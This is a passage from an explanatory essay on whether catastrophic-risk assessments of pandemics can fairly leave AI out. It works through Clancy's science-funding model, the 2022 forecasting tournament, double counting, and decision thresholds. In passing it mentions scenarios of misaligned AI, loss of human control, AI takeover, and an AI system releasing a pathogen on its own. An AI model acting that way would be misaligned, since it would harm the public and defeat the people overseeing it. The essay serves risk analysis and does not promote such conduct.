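# Assessing long-run risks without AI: when the omission is fair and when it misleads

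## What does a risk assessment measure when it leaves AI out?

A global catastrophic risk assessment estimates how likely an event is to severely harm human civilisation, how bad the harm would be and what might reduce it. Governments and philanthropic funders commission such assessments for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now often listed as a danger too. It also affects several of the other dangers. For example, software that speeds up biology can help people develop vaccines or build weapons. Many analysts of the other dangers nonetheless *bracket out* AI, meaning they hold it fixed, exclude it, or assume that its effects do not matter to the answer.

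Suppose a funder wants to know how dangerous biotechnology will be over the rest of this century, and an analyst who sets AI aside reports a 10% chance of a severe pandemic. That figure may be the chance in a future where AI stalls, or in an imagined world that never had AI. The funder will probably read it as the actual chance of such a pandemic, which could be very different.

### Why analysts set AI aside

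The most defensible reason for leaving AI out is that its risk is hard to estimate. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They could estimate how often asteroids of each size hit Earth. One about three kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits roughly every ten million years. For AI they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and they could not tell with any confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade. An analyst who includes AI in a pandemic estimate adds that uncertainty to it, and may fear that it will outweigh everything else in the model.

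Expertise and funding are both divided by type of risk. At RAND, different pairs of authors covered AI and pandemics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, Andrew Reddie and two co-authors observe that many institutions still work sector by sector, although the risks from AI cut across sectors. The economist Matt Clancy told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the funder Open Philanthropy had separate programmes for biosecurity and AI. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. He left out risks from AI itself partly because major labs drive AI progress, and they operate outside the academic system that the grants he was considering would speed up.

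CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that focusing on AI alone may distract from basic gaps in biosecurity. Its researchers argued that even non-experts can find the basic information and resources for biological harm without AI.

These are reasons for dividing up the work, but they aren't evidence that AI makes little difference to pandemic risk. Uncertainty about AI's effect is actually a reason to include it. If nobody can tell whether AI will halve the risk or double it, an estimate of pandemic risk should have a wide range, and a model without AI will produce one that is too narrow. CSET's point shows that biological risk is plainly above zero without AI, but not how much AI adds.

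### "Second-order" has two meanings

An analyst who leaves AI out may defend the choice by calling AI's influence on other risks "second-order". The term has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean *indirect*, as when AI changes biology and biology changes the risk of a pandemic. It can also mean *small*, as with a correction that hardly changes the answer.

Smallness is the mathematician's sense. If an input x changes by an amount δ, the new value of some quantity f is approximately

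f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·δ + ½·f″(x)·δ²

and mathematicians call the last term second-order because it contains δ squared. When δ is 0.01, δ² is 0.0001, and the term rarely matters. When δ is 3, δ² is 9, and the "correction" may outweigh the term before it. So even here the smallness depends on the size of the change.

AI's effect on a risk can be large even when it is indirect. If AI affects a risk by changing biology, the size of the effect is how much AI changes biology multiplied by how much that change alters the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) assumes that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make one. On that assumption, an AI tutor that doubled the number of such people would indirectly double the risk. Strict proportionality is surely too simple, since most people who could make a pathogen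 have no wish to, and the few who do may not be the ones whom AI helps. But the indirect effect can be large without strict proportionality, as long as AI changes biology a lot and that change strongly affects the risk.

Modest indirect effects can also compound. A common heuristic in national security work, which FAS adopts for AI, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the three. If AI raised each by 30%, the risk would grow by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. If AI cut each by 30%, the risk would fall to about a third of its original level.

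The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for a situation or event that can make an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) more likely, but need not be one itself. War is an example, because it might push governments to develop or use weapons that threaten the species even if the fighting itself never does. A forecast of nuclear risk would include war even though its effect is indirect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies Ord's term to AI.

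### Four numbers that go by one name

If the indirectness of AI's influence doesn't settle whether an assessment can leave AI out, the analyst has to say what the pandemic figure measures. That depends partly on *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society so much that past trends in growth, health and risk stop being a guide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century and a 40% chance of not arriving. In futures without it, the chance of a severe pandemic is 10%. In futures with it, the chance is 4%, because better vaccines and surveillance outweigh the help that attackers get. Suppose also that the chance would be 6% in an imagined world with no AI of any kind. This example involves four different quantities. People call the first three "non-AI risk" or confuse them with it, and the last is what AI itself adds or takes away.

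| Quantity | The question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-world risk | How likely is a severe pandemic, with all that AI may do? | 6.4% |
| Risk without transformative AI | How likely is one if transformative AI does not arrive? | 10% |
| No-AI-world risk | How likely would one be in a world with no AI at all? | 6% |
| AI's net contribution | How much risk does AI add or remove on balance? | +0.4 points |

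The actual-world risk is an average over the two kinds of future, each weighted by its likelihood:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 4.0% + 2.4% = 6.4%

That is the number the funder asked for. An analyst who reports 10% has answered a different question, and a funder who takes that figure as the answer overestimates the danger by more than half. The 10% figure is right for a funder whose plan would work only if transformative AI did not arrive, provided the funder remembers that such futures have a 40% chance.

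The 10% and 6% figures describe different worlds, although both seem to be "without AI", which can make the gap look like a mistake. A future in which transformative AI never arrives may still have a lot of AI, including systems that can coach an attacker but can't produce a cure in time. Transformative AI might also fail to arrive because a pandemic wrecked the society that was building it, a kind of scenario Clancy described to 80,000 Hours. Every such future counts as one without transformative AI and raises the pandemic rate for that group, even though the absence of AI didn't cause the pandemic. Statisticians distinguish the two ideas by writing P(pandemic | no transformative AI) for the chance of a pandemic among futures where transformative AI happens not to arrive, and P(pandemic | do(no AI)) for the chance if someone could remove AI while leaving the rest of the world's starting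 conditions alone.

A study that extrapolates from past data comes closest to measuring the risk in a world without AI. It still holds AI at the level present in that data, so its baseline is a world where AI exists but has stopped changing.

AI's net contribution is 6.4% minus 6%, or 0.4 points. If the no-AI figure is 6% for both kinds of future, AI adds four points in futures where it falls short of transformative and removes two in futures where it is transformative. Weighted by likelihood, these effects are +1.6 and −1.2 points, which almost cancel. An analyst who saw only the net figure might decide that AI hardly matters to pandemics.

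Each of those may itself be a net figure, left after larger effects partly cancel. Across all futures, AI might add five points of risk by helping attackers and remove 4.6 by helping defenders. A funder who could block half of the attackers' help without reducing the defenders' would then cut 2.5 points from a total of 6.4, about six times AI's net contribution of 0.4. The funder could not have spotted that opportunity from the net figure alone.

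Such subtractions need care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that when risks interact, an analyst must work out the expected loss from each within the whole system, because the interactions may change the losses. For example, how much an AI model helps an attacker depends on what vaccines and sensors AI has already given the defender. If one team measures the five points in isolation and another measures the 4.6, we can't expect the difference to be meaningful.

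### Where does an AI-assisted pandemic get counted?

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a virus, releases it and kills more than half of humanity. A risk assessment could classify this as a biological catastrophe or an AI catastrophe, and existing work supports either classification.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise that Clancy relies on, asked forecasters for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The pathogen would count whether or not its designers had used AI, so a forecaster who answered the question properly was estimating the actual risk, including any contribution from AI.

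*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a section on bioterrorism. The tournament's organisers also ran a later study of disagreements about AI, which their research director, Ezra Karger, described in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The study's cluster of bad AI outcomes included cases in which an AI system, through misuse or misalignment (goals at odds with what people want), cut the human population by half or more. The same virus would probably count as one of these outcomes too.

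The RAND assessment has room for it in both places. In their summary table, Willis and colleagues list the amplification of existing risks, pandemics among them, as a consequence of AI, and they give pandemics a separate row. This does no damage in their case, because they attach no probability to AI that anyone could add to the rest. Where there are probabilities, the rule for two overlapping categories is

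P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the risk of a severe pandemic is 6.4%, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 8% and the chance of both is 2%, then the chance of at least one is 12.4%, whereas adding the first two figures gives 14.4%.

Adding up forecasts is a poor way to detect the problem afterwards. One forum user added up the forecasts for separate causes of global catastrophe on the prediction platform Metaculus, got 132%, and guessed that part of the excess was overlap between AI and biology. A comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post about forecasts of this kind, offers a more innocent explanation: a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both happen, so the categories are not exclusive even if each event appears only once. Different people had also answered the different questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling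 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the coverage and categories of earlier surveys of AI catastrophe as seeming "fairly subjective". That is about right for the invented virus, since its category depends on who drew up the list.

The virus can also be left out of every account. An essay from May 2023 gives an idea of how much risk could be omitted this way. The essay, a team's entry in Open Philanthropy's contest on AI risk, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, exists by 2070. The team started with a 26% chance of some AGI-related catastrophe, derived from public forecasts and a model of AI timelines. They then built a tree of scenarios from four variables: competitive pressure, the speed of AI's final advance, the number of leading AI systems and whether those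 systems were aligned with human aims. They assigned their own probabilities to the branches and judged, for each scenario, whether people had lost control of the AI and whether humanity could recover.

Of the 26 points, 11.7 were unrecoverable. Loss of control accounted for 5.7 of these and everything else for 6.0. The 6.0 included people using an obedient AGI to engineer a pandemic and uses of AGI that make a nuclear winter more likely, so pandemics alone must account for less than 6.0.

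The numbers are guesses that the team assembled from a literature review, and it later conceded that it should have talked to some researchers. One commenter also objected that an AI-designed pandemic need not differ much from the kinds that biosecurity already prepares for. But the accounting problem remains even if the 6.0 is far off. If a biosecurity analyst leaves AI-assisted attacks to the AI specialists, and the specialists focus on loss of control, neither will report the risk from those attacks, whatever the true figure is.

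Critch and Krueger (2020) had made an omission from the AI side three years earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda for technical researchers who wanted to reduce the risk that AI leads to human extinction. Under the heading "Hazardous deliverables", they set aside dangerous technologies that advanced AI might help people develop, and gave nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as earlier examples. They counted this among several "extremely costly" possibilities outside their agenda, and suggested that related principles of safe oversight could deal with it.

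This division of labour was reasonable in 2020. Critch and Krueger judged the AI systems of the day too limited to pose existential risks, and their research directions concerned the behaviour of AI systems, not the regulation of laboratories. But they treated AI's indirect effects unevenly. They left indirect harms out of their agenda, yet one of their reasons for working on AI safety was an indirect benefit, that safe AI could automate measures against other catastrophes.

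One way to close the gap is to assess all global catastrophic risks in a single study, which Baum and Barrett proposed and began work on in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. It would take less work to adopt a counting rule, under which the biology estimate could cover every severe pandemic, whatever tools its makers used, and the AI estimate could cover the remaining AI catastrophes. Each of these catastrophes would then be counted exactly once, but the biology team would be estimating the actual-world risk, so its members would have to form a view about AI.

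## How does a careful study set AI aside?

Clancy's study of science funding shows how much an analyst can say about biological risk without a detailed view of AI. AI appears in his opening scenario, his discount rate and his treatment of other people's forecasts, but he never has to describe what it does, because a few explicit assumptions remove it from the final comparison. The figures below come from Clancy's May 2024 revision.

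Clancy's study considers a philanthropist who could pay for better scientific institutions, for example by funding trials of how government agencies award grants. If this funding works, science speeds up. People become richer and live longer, but a discovery that lets small groups engineer deadly viruses may also come sooner. Delaying that discovery is valuable in the study partly because of AI. In Clancy's scenario, AI built outside the universities could transform society and supply a defence before slower science made such viruses possible, so the delay might avert the danger altogether.

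### A year of science or a year's delay

Clancy compares a history in which science carries on as usual with a hypothetical one in which the world stops doing science for a year and then resumes. The difference in human welfare between the two measures the value of an average year of science. Clancy assumes that any extra science the philanthropist buys is about as valuable as average science.

The harm from science comes from what he calls the *time of perils*, the period in which new biological capabilities raise each person's yearly risk of death from engineered pandemics by an amount d. Pausing science for a year delays the start of this period by a year.

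He introduces the argument with a parent who knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born, and who can delay it by one year. Let U be the welfare of the child over a lifetime, and suppose the grandchild would have the same. Without the delay, the child lives through one more dangerous year, at an expected cost of dU. A child who dies has no children, so the grandchild's life is at stake as well and the cost is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly, and only the grandchild enjoys them: a fraction x of extra welfare from higher income and a fraction y from longer life. The parent should let science go ahead if

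2dU < (x + y)U

The *break-even risk*, at which costs equal benefits, is therefore d* = (x + y)/2.

To estimate x, Clancy uses a scale on which a year of healthy life at today's income is worth 2, and higher income adds its natural logarithm. He estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. That adds about 0.0025 to each year's 2, so x is 0.125%. For y, he starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of the rise, or 0.19 years, which makes y about 0.261%. Then

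d* = (0.125% + 0.261%)/2 ≈ 0.2%

The parent should accept the year of science unless the time of perils kills more than about two extra people per thousand every year. Clancy thinks the true break-even probably lies between 0.1% and 0.4%. The break-even also depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If great-grandchildren count too, the loss rises to 3dU, the gain doubles to 2(x + y)U, and the break-even rises to 0.26%.

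The full model replaces the family with the world's population and adds dates. The perils begin after 15 years. The benefits take 74 years, because a discovery needs about 20 to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. A virus could spread that far in weeks or months. So for the first 59 years of the perils, the only effect of the extra year of science is that the perils begin earlier.

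Clancy built two versions. In the simpler one, a pause permanently lowers the population growth rate by a tiny amount, which adds up to a lot of people over the centuries. In the other, births stay at 130 million a year and medical progress gradually slows. For putting a value on science, he prefers the second, which he calls the more realistic model of health.

### The tournament behind the risk figures

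Nobody can measure d directly from past data, so Clancy derived it from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record in short-term forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students.

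Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, one kind of participant to each, and could revise them. Next the organisers merged superforecaster groups with expert groups for another round of argument and revision, and finally everyone saw what the other groups had concluded. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, they also rewarded some participants for correctly predicting their peers' answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially moved the other.

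Clancy relied mainly on the question about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The median superforecaster gave this a 4% chance by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave it 10.25%. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the 14 experts are not a representative sample of their field.

The evidence on extinction is even more limited. The organisers worried that written arguments about it would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. Seven biorisk experts completed the second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

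These forecasts include viruses that people design with AI's help, but it is less clear where an AI system that released a pathogen by itself would belong. Other questions covered bioweapon attacks by states and by non-state actors. The organisers defined a non-state actor, Williams explains, as an individual, group or organisation without direct official ties to a government, and an AI system may be none of these.

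The experts gave much higher odds of mass death from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, yet the two groups made fairly similar forecasts of bioweapon attacks and laboratory leaks. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes that the narrower questions didn't cover, such as a release by an AI. Another explanation Williams offers is that one or both groups hadn't connected their overall estimates to their estimates of the particular routes.

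### How AI leaves the comparison

Clancy's time of perils covers only biological dangers. He excludes AI's own dangers because companies drive AI progress, and that is a good reason when the decision is about grants to universities. If those grants don't change when or how advanced AI arrives, its dangers are the same in both histories he compares and cancel out when he subtracts one from the other. But that argument covers AI only as a separate hazard. AI's effects on biology can still change how much harm an extra year of perils does.

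The prospect of transformative AI enters the model as a discount. Clancy uses the term *epistemic regime* for a period in which historical trends still help to predict what a policy will do. Explosive growth from AI would end the present one, and so would an AI takeover, a nuclear war that wrecked civilisation, or anything else that made the effects of policy impossible to foresee. He gives the regime a constant yearly chance of ending, which he builds from three parts:

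| Way of leaving the regime | Yearly chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1.6% | Panellists in an Open Philanthropy contest gave AGI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10% to 45% |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.08% | Ord's estimate of extinction risk by 2100, minus the part due to AI |
| Major economic break | 0.3% | One break in the trend of productivity growth in about 300 years |

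The total is 1.98%, which Clancy rounds to 2%, so the chance p that the regime survives any given year is 0.98. AI accounts for about four-fifths of the chance that it ends.

The model weights welfare t years from now in proportion to pᵗ, the chance that the regime has lasted until then. The weight is 0.98¹⁵, or 0.74, when the perils begin after 15 years, and 0.22 when the benefits of science arrive after 74 years. If we remove the AI part of the yearly chance of leaving the regime, the other two parts total 0.38%, and the weight after 74 years is 0.75. The possibility of transformative AI thus removes about 70% of the weight that distant benefits would otherwise have, and a much smaller share of the weight on early dangers. Clancy calls his value of p conservative because it strengthens the case for a pause.

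What happens after the regime ends drops out through an assumption about the policy. Clancy writes total welfare as

V = Σ [ pᵗ·n(t)·u(t) + (1 − pᵗ)·n̂(t)·û(t) ]

where n(t) is the number of people alive in year t and u(t) is the welfare of each while the regime lasts. The symbols with hats are the same quantities after it has ended. He assumes that pausing science changes neither p nor anything with a hat. The second term is then identical in both histories and cancels. The answer comes out the same whether life after transformative AI is wonderful or nobody is left to live it.

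This spares Clancy from forecasting a period that, by definition, he can't forecast. It also leaves out more than the effects of AI itself. Suppose an engineered pandemic kills someone in 2045 who would have lived a long and prosperous life after transformative AI arrived in 2060. The model counts only the 15 years before 2060 as lost. It likewise excludes any good that a university discovery does after that date.

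The discount creates a further problem because the tournament asked for all-things-considered odds. Someone might give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 because they expect AI to transform the world first. Clancy needs that person's estimate of the chance if the regime lasts, so he divides each forecast by the probability that it does.

He also takes that chance from the tournament. He uses a year of global economic growth above 15% as a stand-in for transformative AI. AI experts gave such a year a 25% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 2.75%. After adding the chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pandemics, he gets a 30.1% chance of leaving the regime by 2100 on the experts' figures and 3.65% on the superforecasters'. The experts' 10.25% thus becomes 10.25%/0.70, or about 14.6%.

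| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, as given | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, if the regime lasts | 0.25% | 1.52% | 4.16% |
| Biorisk experts, as given | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Biorisk experts, if the regime lasts | 1.26% | 9.06% | 14.62% |

The division is too blunt because it treats every future in which the regime ends by 2100 as free of engineered pandemics, even though a pandemic could come in 2040 and transformative AI in 2090. If both events have constant yearly chances, the experts' figure should be about 12%. This error makes the perils look worse, so it works against Clancy's eventual conclusion.

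Using two views of AI in one study is harder to defend. Clancy's discount assumes a 2% yearly chance that the regime ends, which gives it a 21% chance of lasting until 2100. The superforecasters' answers imply 96%. Clancy is right to interpret their pandemic forecasts in light of their own beliefs about AI, but he then accepts their judgement for pandemics and rejects it for the discount. He argues, fairly, that their forecasts stop at 2100 and that the regime could end in ways the tournament didn't ask about. However, most of the gap comes from his much higher estimate for AI.

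Much of AI's influence is still in the numbers after all this. The 14.62% is close to what the previous section called the risk without transformative AI. A chatbot that coaches a terrorist through laboratory work in 2032 doesn't end the regime, so d still includes whatever effect the forecasters expected from such help, as well as from AI-designed vaccines. Clancy himself cites AI's power to lower the barriers to biological weapons as a reason to take the time of perils seriously.

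We don't know how much AI help the forecasters had in mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Later surveys have included direct questions about AI and biology.

Clancy's estimates of the benefits of science account for AI much less than the forecasts of danger do, because they are based on past trends in income and life expectancy, mostly from decades when AI contributed little. If AI makes biologists more productive in the 2030s without transforming society, the forecasts include the added danger, at least in principle, but the benefit estimates omit the added cures.

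### What the model finds

To estimate deaths from the pandemic forecasts, Clancy assumes that a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a worse one short of extinction kills 20%. In the experts' forecasts, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic of either size, or of extinction, rises from 0.18% to 0.58% when the perils begin around 2037. Each person's yearly risk of dying in such an event rises from 0.0075% to 0.0460%, an increase, d, of 0.0385 percentage points. For superforecasters, d is 0.0021 percentage points. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so the experts' d is equivalent to an extra year like 2021 every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' d to one every 48 years.

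The chance that everyone dies accounts for more than half of the experts' d (0.0228 of 0.0385). That part comes from the survey that seven of the experts completed.

Clancy reports the value of science as a multiple. A result of 50 means the average dollar spent on science does 50 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | Simpler model | More realistic health |
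|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' d (0.0021%) | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' d (0.0385%) | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even d | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

Science does more good than harm by a wide margin on either set of forecasts. The experts' d is less than a third of the lower break-even, and the superforecasters' d would have to be too low by a factor of more than 60 to change the answer. The start date of the perils also matters little. If they were to begin next year without a pause in science, the break-even in the simpler model would fall only from 0.1545% to 0.132%.

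These results count extinction as a large number of deaths and nothing more. If everyone dies, however, nobody reaches the next regime, and the welfare in it no longer cancels. Clancy therefore adds an extension in which the value of a year of science falls by

dₓ · (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − dₓ)) · E[V*]

Here dₓ is the yearly chance of extinction during the perils, and E[V*] is the expected value of everything after the present regime ends. The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity survives to the end of that regime. With these numbers it is almost 1, so the loss is roughly dₓ multiplied by E[V*].

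The gains from science are small compared with the value of a whole future. In the model with more realistic health, a year of the world's science is worth about eight days of present world welfare using the experts' d, and 11 using the superforecasters'. The experts' dₓ, the chance of losing the future, is 0.02286%. At that probability, the expected loss of a future worth 95 years of present world welfare cancels out the eight days, so anyone who values the future more highly than that should prefer the pause. In the simpler model, where science is worth more, the threshold is 472 years. With the superforecasters' dₓ of 0.00016%, the threshold is about 19,000 years in the model with more realistic health and 91,000 in the simpler one.

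Many people would say that civilisation has more than 95 good years ahead of it, and Clancy accepts that reasonable valuations of the future favour a pause if the experts are right. On the superforecasters' figures, favouring a pause requires much more concern for distant generations. With a stable population and slowly rising incomes, a supporter would have to discount future welfare by no more than about 0.05% a year. But Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of present welfare, which exceeds every threshold above.

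AI re-enters the calculation through E[V*]. On Clancy's own rates, about four-fifths of exits from the present regime involve transformative AI, so choosing a value for E[V*] mostly means valuing the world after transformative AI, including the cases where AI destroys it. Clancy doesn't choose a value and reports only the value at which the decision would flip.

Better science might bring the perils closer but also make them less deadly. Clancy calculates that a programme that sped up science by a year would reduce extinction risk overall if it also permanently cut the yearly risk by about 2%. He estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26%, so he doesn't expect this effect to be enough to justify faster science.

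### Why Clancy keeps the two goals apart

The answer now depends on whose extinction forecast one believes, and Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. He also suspects that the more worried participants are pessimistic in general. The third of respondents most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. In an earlier study, specialists' midpoint estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one.

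Evidence since his revision gives this preference little support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. These findings remove one possible reason for siding with the superforecasters, though they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

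Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that the pace of basic biology still affects when the perils begin. It might not, because the dangerous discoveries may already be in the literature and become usable once AI improves, in which case a pause would come too late. He then gives a 50% chance that faster science can't shorten the perils by producing countermeasures sooner.

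25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

This is his estimate of the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. With even odds between experts and superforecasters, it would be 12.5%. Multiplying the numbers also relies on his view that the three questions are largely separate, but fast progress in AI could change the answers to all three.

Clancy advises treating extinction risk "seriously, but separately". He thinks funders should pursue faster science and lower risk in parallel, giving more weight to faster science, and mostly disregard how one affects the other. He compares this with climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidise renewable energy at the same time. Economists generally prefer a separate policy for each problem, and Clancy believes suitable ones exist here, though he doesn't examine them in detail. He makes an exception to this separation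 for unusually dangerous fields such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities.

A 6% chance of being wrong doesn't justify the separation by itself, because the losses in that 6% could exceed the gains in the other 94%. Clancy concedes this but doesn't do the calculation, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. As a rough estimate, multiplying the experts' yearly extinction risk by 6.25% gives a risk of about 0.0014% for each year of science, compared with a benefit of about ten days of present world welfare. Ignoring any extinction risk that faster science might remove, the two balance if the future is worth roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. That is far above the experts' threshold of 95 years, but well within the range of values that people who worry about extinction put on the future.

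## When can an effect be left out without changing the decision?

Most omissions do no harm. Whether an omission matters depends on the decision as well as the estimate. A funder can use a figure for pandemic risk that is wrong by a factor of two and still pick the best programme if that programme is well ahead of the others. When two programmes are almost level, a 5% error may be enough to make the funder pick the wrong one.

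### Effects that are the same under every option

Clancy could leave out AI's own dangers because they were the same in both of the histories he compared. The reasoning is general. Suppose the value of an option c is

V(c) = S(c) + A

where S(c) depends on the choice and A does not. The difference between options 1 and 2 is then S(1) − S(2). A has cancelled, and it doesn't matter how large it is or whether anyone can estimate it.

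Suppose a funder could stockpile protective masks. Without AI, the chance of a severe pandemic is 10%, and the masks would lower it to 8%. If AI creates a new danger that masks don't protect against, and this adds five percentage points whether or not the funder buys them, the chance is 15% without masks and 13% with them. The masks still lower the chance by two percentage points.

Suppose instead that AI adds the five points by making familiar kinds of attack more common, and that masks still prevent a fifth of the resulting pandemics. Masks then lower the chance from 15% to 12%, so they are worth three points instead of two. Because AI interacts with the choice in this way, an analyst who left it out would wrongly rank masks below a programme worth 2.5 points.

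It is easy to assume, without noticing, that effects don't interact. Clancy at least states his assumption that a pause in science does not affect welfare after the present regime ends.

Cancellation also depends on what the decision-maker wants. Someone trying to minimise expected deaths can leave out a danger that is the same either way, but a government that has promised to keep the total risk below 10% has to count it. In the first version of the example, masks seem to keep that promise if the analyst ignores AI, because the risk comes to 8%. The actual risk is 13%, so the government needs to do something else as well.

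### Effects too small to reach the break-even

Even when AI interacts with the choice, an analyst can ignore it if its largest credible effect is too small to change which option is best. In Clancy's study, the lower of the two break-even levels of danger is 3.4 times the level that the experts' forecasts imply. Whatever the experts overlooked about AI would therefore have to more than triple the danger before science did more harm than good.

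An analyst who is confident that AI can't change the decision doesn't need to model it further. But for a funder who also values the future that extinction would prevent, the experts' figures may leave no margin for omitting AI.

The test uses the largest credible effect because the most likely one can mislead. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $150 million and would avert $100 million of expected losses if AI had no effect. There is an 80% chance that AI has none, and a 20% chance that it raises the losses averted to $600 million. An analyst who considers only the likeliest case rejects the factory. On average, however, the factory averts

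0.8 × $100m + 0.2 × $600m = $200m

and is worth $50 million more than it costs. That $50 million is the *expected value of including uncertainty* (EVIU). It measures how much better people do, on average, if they choose with the whole range of possibilities in mind than if they treat a single best guess as certain. Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a textbook chapter first published in 1990, present decision analysis as a way to put Socrates' awareness of his own ignorance to practical use.

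The standard illustration is a trip to the airport. In Henrion's version, *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, a traveller who plans with the median time for each part of the journey would leave home 80 minutes before departure and miss the plane about half the time. Allowing for the uncertainty, the best time to leave is about 110 minutes before departure, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting at the gate for a while.

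The average journey time wouldn't solve the traveller's problem, because being late is so much worse than being early. An average is enough for the vaccine factory, whose value rises in proportion to the losses it averts. A funder who used the average of $200 million would make the right choice, whereas leaving AI out amounts to using $100 million. An analyst can therefore sometimes replace the whole range of AI's effects with one number, but it has to be an average that includes the unlikely, large effects.

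Energy planners have a similar problem, because models that cover many possible futures are hard to solve. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) uses a measure closely related to the EVIU, called the "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty". This is the expected loss from planning for average conditions and then facing the full range of possible conditions.

The funder could also pay for research into AI's effect before deciding. If the research revealed the truth, the funder would build the factory only in the 20% of cases where AI raises the losses, and would gain $450 million each time. That averages $90 million, which is $40 million more than building the factory regardless, so the research is worth up to $40 million. *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* explains that such knowledge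 is valuable because the best option can change with the value of the unknown variable. If AI could raise the losses averted to $140 million at most, the factory would be a bad investment whatever the research found, so both the research and a more detailed model of AI would be worthless for this decision.

Analysts usually apply the test to one omitted effect at a time. This is a weakness because several effects may together exceed the break-even point although each one falls short of it.

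### Do the effects add or multiply?

Suppose the experts in Clancy's study overlooked two developments, one in biotechnology and one in AI, each of which would double the danger by itself. Neither alone would reach the factor of 3.4 needed to reverse the recommendation. If the effects add, the danger triples and faster science is still worthwhile, but if they multiply, the danger quadruples and the recommendation reverses.

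The gap between adding and multiplying grows quickly with the size of the effects:

| Each development raises the base risk | Effects added | Effects multiplied | Share of the true total that adding misses, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5% | 1.10 times | 1.1025 times | 0.2% |
| Twofold | 3 times | 4 times | 25% |
| Tenfold | 19 times | 100 times | 81% |

A second-order Taylor expansion shows where the gap comes from. Let the risk f depend on the state of biotechnology b and the state of AI a. If these change by β and α,

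f(b + β, a + α) ≈ f + f_b·β + f_a·α + ½·f_bb·β² + ½·f_aa·α² + f_ab·α·β

where the subscripts mark rates of change. The last term is the interaction. An analyst who estimates each effect separately and adds them leaves it out. If the two effects multiply a base risk r, and α and β are the proportional increases, the sum is exact:

r(1 + β)(1 + α) = r(1 + β + α + αβ)

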